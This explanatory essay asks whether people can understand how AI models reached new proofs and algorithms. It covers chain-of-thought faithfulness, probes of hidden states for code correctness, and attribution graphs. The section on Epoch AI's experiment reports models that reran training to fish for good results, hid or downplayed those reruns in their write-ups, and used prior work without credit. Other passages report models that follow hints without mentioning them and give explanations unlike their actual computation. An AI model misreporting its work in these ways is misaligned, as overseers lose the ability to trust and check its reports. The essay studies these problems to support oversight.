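In August 2026, two months before its release of 722 manuscripts, OpenAI published ten results. Most are theorems, such as new limits on how densely spheres can fill space, rather than algorithms. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then wrote formal proofs in Lean. For each result, OpenAI also released "a model's narration of its thinking process".

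Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that a model reconstructed these stories from reasoning traces that OpenAI has not published. Readers can compare the mathematics in a walkthrough with the paper and the Lean proof, but only someone with the traces can check a claim about how the construction was found, such as that small cases suggested it. The model also had the end of each proof available when it wrote the story. People who write up a proof after finding it tend to leave out their false starts, and a model trained on their papers may well do the same.

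Experts had better evidence for one earlier result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, points out that the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, shows how it reached the proof. Several mathematicians commented on that route. Aaronson also suggests that people had missed the answer because most had tried to prove Erdős right, and because the counterexample needed algebraic number theory, which few specialists in this kind of geometry know.

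### What written reasoning leaves out

Even the original chain of thought may omit what determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

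The result may also apply less to long proofs, because more of the work has to appear in the text. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it would struggle to find a 60-page proof without writing down intermediate results. Still, a model could recall the central idea from its training and write it down with no sign of where it came from.

If a chain of thought doesn't mention something, that is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't do it. An admission is much stronger evidence that it did, particularly when it contradicts the model's final account of its work.

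### Write-ups that oversold the work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports several such contradictions. Their group, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. After adjusting for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

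Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance make a useless method look good. If a method has no effect and its scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The transcripts show that the models had recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

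The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, even though these contributed little, and barely credited earlier work that the models had drawn on in their reasoning. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It searched the project's code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial version of SDPO, but never mentioned this. Owen and Bye cannot tell whether such omissions reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

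These accounts were misleading about both why the methods worked and how the models arrived at them. A sceptical reader could discover the first problem without the transcripts, by removing the supposed mechanism and retraining. The borrowed ideas and the reruns would have been much harder to detect from the finished work. The evidence comes from a handful of attempts at one task, so we know that models can write such accounts but not how often they do.

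It is also unclear how much a model's explanations help people find faults in code. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether model-written programs were correct. Training the model to win human approval did not make its programs correct more often, but it raised the share of wrong programs that people accepted by about 18 percentage points. Criticism seems more useful. OpenAI reported that year that code reviewers using CriticGPT, a model trained to point out faults, did better than unaided reviewers about 60% of the time, though the model also reported faults that did not exist. Neither experiment tested a model's explanation of why its own algorithm works. Such an explanation could direct a reviewer to the weak step or make the reviewer less suspicious of it.

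### Reading a model's hidden states

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights are public, each list has 2,560 numbers.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a hidden state. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used one to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task:

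1. Give the model one of 444 tasks and record the hidden state at the last token of the task, before the model writes any code.
2. Let the model write a program, run the tests, and note whether it passes.
3. For four-fifths of the tasks, find weights that make the weighted sum of the numbers high when the program passed and low when it failed. (The procedure first compresses the 2,560 numbers into a shorter list.)
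4. Calculate the same sum for the remaining tasks and see how well it predicts the outcomes.

The last step is essential because 2,560 weights can nearly always be chosen to fit the outcomes of only about 355 tasks perfectly, even if those outcomes are random.

The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen fail. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Di Cicco repeated the procedure with 50 random divisions of the tasks and got an average AUC of 0.88. The length of the task description alone gave 0.66. The probe still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states.

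This probe probably detects how hard the task is for this model. It cannot have detected a bug, because no program existed yet. Its output could help someone decide which programs to test most carefully, but it wouldn't show which line is wrong.

Probes have more general limits too. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe may partly learn to solve the task itself instead of reading an answer the model has already worked out. Even if an outside formula can extract some information from a hidden state, the model may not be able to use it.

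Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, applied probes to agents that edit real software. They collected 22,714 runs by two models on 1,231 tasks. The probes predicted, with an AUC of up to 0.83, whether the current version of the code passed its tests. Probes trained on shuffled outcomes had an AUC of 0.50. The original probes also worked on a second benchmark without further training.

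The probes also did better than chance at predicting the state of the code up to about 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues conclude that the models represent programs they have not written yet. But half of the runs contained no more than two edits, so the code 25 steps later may often have been unchanged. A probe that only detected whether a task was easy would also predict well many steps ahead.

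### Does the signal carry over to other programs?

Researchers can judge a finished program by comparing the model's hidden states for correct and incorrect solutions to the same task. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) subtracted the hidden state for one solution from that for the other across many pairs, then extracted the main direction of difference. A new program scores high if its hidden state lies far in the "correct" direction.

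The test used four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model had to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use common software libraries, selecting the program by the internal score was correct 50% to 56% of the time. Selecting it by asking the models how confident they were was correct at most 41% of the time.

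The probability that a model assigns to the text of each program did far worse, at about 5%. One likely reason is that language models had written all the wrong programs, while the right one was always the benchmark's reference solution. The models apparently assigned higher probabilities to text in the style of other models. The internal score may also partly measure style, but style can't be the whole explanation, because the score also helped to rank programs that the models had written themselves. On another benchmark, HumanEval, choosing the program with the highest score raised the success rate by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for a program trained specifically to rank code.

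Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, examined how much the result depends on such choices. They varied the calculation, the wording of the prompt, the tokens from which they read the hidden states, and the programs they used to find the direction. The last of these made a big difference on BigCodeBench:

| Programs used to find the direction | Right choice on BigCodeBench | Right choice on HumanEval |
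|---|---|---|
| the same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, a set of simple tasks | 35% | 43% |
| tasks and programs written by a model | 22% | 42% |

No single set-up was best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, averaging the hidden states over the whole program usually worked better than reading only the last token, but on HumanEval it usually worked worse.

The researchers also tried to remove differences in style. They made wrong programs by changing one detail of a right one, such as + to −. A direction based on these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83% accuracy on BigCodeBench. But when used to choose among the benchmark's own four programs, it was right only 20% of the time, compared with 57% for a direction based on the original wrong programs. On HumanEval, the drop was small, from 53% to 48%.

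Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising a damaged copy of a program is different from judging programs written independently. This is discouraging for someone with a new machine-written algorithm, because the algorithm will differ from the examples used to find the direction, and there may be no correct and incorrect versions of it to start from.

### Splitting hidden states into features

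A single number in a hidden state is hard to interpret because models use the same numbers for many purposes. One number might respond to Python code, academic citations and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these uses:

1. An encoder turns the hidden state x into a much longer list, and sets every entry below a certain threshold to zero. Only a few entries remain.
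2. A decoder multiplies each remaining entry by a fixed direction and adds up the results, which gives an approximation x̂ of the original hidden state.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries) as small as possible. The first part rewards accuracy, and λ determines how strongly training discourages the use of many entries.
4. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry, which they call a feature, and try to name what those texts have in common.

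In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched the features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for signs of whether its next program would be correct. Their best feature for errors flagged 98.5% of the wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. Their best feature for correct code responded mostly to formatting, and only 36.2% of the programs it flagged were correct.

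The reported numbers don't support their description of the first feature as a reliable predictor of errors. If both features were tested on the same programs, the figures imply that between 59% and 71% of those programs were wrong. Flagging every program would therefore have caught all the wrong ones and been correct 59% to 71% of the time. The first feature's AUC of about 0.6 also suggests that it did little better than guessing.

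To test whether features influence what the model writes, Tahimic and Cheng steered it by adding the direction of another feature, one linked to correct code, to its hidden states during writing. Steering repaired 4% of the wrong programs and broke 15% of the right ones. When they instead prevented the model from using that direction, 84% of the right programs broke, compared with 19% when they blocked an unrelated feature. The model clearly needs the direction for something, but the broken outputs were often just comments or empty text, so the feature may have more to do with writing code at all than with getting it right.

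### Attribution graphs

A feature shows what a hidden state may represent, but not how the model got there. Attribution graphs try to connect the features into a chain of causes. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and choose the output token to explain.
2. Replace part of each layer with a transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what that part of the layer will output instead of copying what goes in.
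3. Add the transcoders' mistakes as separate terms, so that the final output stays the same.
4. Hold the model's attention fixed, meaning how much each token draws on earlier ones. The contribution of one feature to a later feature is then simple to calculate.
5. Drop the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph from the input, through the features, to the output.

The graph is a hypothesis about the model. Researchers test it by suppressing a feature in the real model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

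In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew a graph for each line of code that Gemma-2-2B wrote. They trained a classifier to detect wrong lines from properties of these graphs, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. For Python, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.80, while methods based on the model's confidence stayed near 0.51. But catching 95% of the wrong lines meant also flagging 78% of the right ones. When the classifier was trained on one programming language and tested on another, its AUC was only 0.53 to 0.62. The labels for right and wrong lines came from GPT-4o rather than from tests, so some may be mistaken.

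In one example, Gemma wrote a binary search that used "high = mid" where it needed "high = mid − 1". The loop ran as long as low was at most high, so if both were 3 and the item at position 3 was larger than the target, the program would keep setting high to 3 and never stop. When the researchers suppressed a single feature, which they interpreted as a habit of "greedy matching", the model wrote the correct line.

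The example shows that the feature influenced this line, but it is less certain that the feature's name is accurate. In the binary search proved correct above, setting hi to mid was right because that loop stops when lo equals hi. Whether the line is an error depends on the rest of the program, and one successful repair can't show that the feature tracks this.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Attribution graphs have given a clearer picture of simple arithmetic. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers directly, without writing any steps. They found two paths that run side by side:

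- **The approximate path** responds to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and produces a sum of roughly 92.
- **The last-digit path** responds to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and produces a sum ending in 5.

Later features combine the two into 95. This works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the last digit determines the answer as long as the approximate path is off by less than 5. Here the approximate path gives 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, the nearest alternative.

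The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it correctly explains why the sum is 95, but it is not how the model had just calculated it.

A likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Neither process requires the explanation to match the calculation. The explanation might have been more accurate if the model had written out the carrying before it answered, because the written steps could then have influenced the answer.

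This was a favourable case because the task was tiny and the researchers already knew how addition works. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Tracing a discovery

The addition study traced a method that the model had learned in training. Finding out how a model invented a new algorithm would require tracing something much larger, which none of the studies above attempts. The studies of code correctness try to predict whether a program is right, which is much easier than explaining where its main idea came from.

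Length is one obstacle. An attribution graph explains a single output token, and in 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the graphs for a prompt of a few dozen words. A typical run in the experiments by Silva and colleagues had 36,000 tokens. If only a tenth of those needed a graph, and each graph took two hours to understand, the analysis would take 7,200 hours, more than three years of full-time work. Models could help read the graphs, but people would then have to trust those models' explanations as well.

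Long reasoning can also limit what a graph shows. Once a model has written down an intermediate result, it can read that result from the text in later steps. A graph for a later token might therefore lead back only to the sentence containing the result. Researchers would have to work out which of thousands of sentences mattered, then trace how the model produced each of those.

When a model uses tools, part of the discovery happens outside the model. An agent may run a program, see an unexpected number and change its plan, so the explanation has to include the program. In a search loop such as AlphaEvolve, the final algorithm may combine changes from many separate model calls, and the hidden states of any one call cannot show why the whole sequence succeeded. Researchers could explain much of the loop's history from a log of every program, prompt and score, without using interpretability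 methods.

Outsiders can probe a model only if they have its weights. The researchers who studied code correctness used models with public weights, but the famous results of 2026 came from unreleased company models. Readers of OpenAI's papers therefore cannot examine its models, although OpenAI could.

### Understanding an algorithm without its history

Arguably, none of this is necessary, because people can study an algorithm without knowing where it came from. The mathematicians who rewrote OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof learned where the exponent 9/4 comes from by working on the proof itself. Similarly, after the OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, Will Sawin improved its construction. The model had shown that the number of unit distances can grow at least as fast as n^(1+ε), with ε around 10^−38. According to Aaronson, Sawin raised the exponent to about 1.014. Such an improvement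 depends on the construction, which the proof gives in full.

The reply is convincing when there is a proof. If Lean accepts the proof and the theorem is stated correctly, it doesn't matter whether the model reasoned its way to the proof, remembered half of it or got lucky. An account of how the proof was found, whether true or false, doesn't affect its validity.

It is less convincing when the evidence for an algorithm is a score, because the finished program doesn't show how many attempts that score took. In Epoch AI's experiment, readers needed to know about the reruns to judge whether the methods worked at all.
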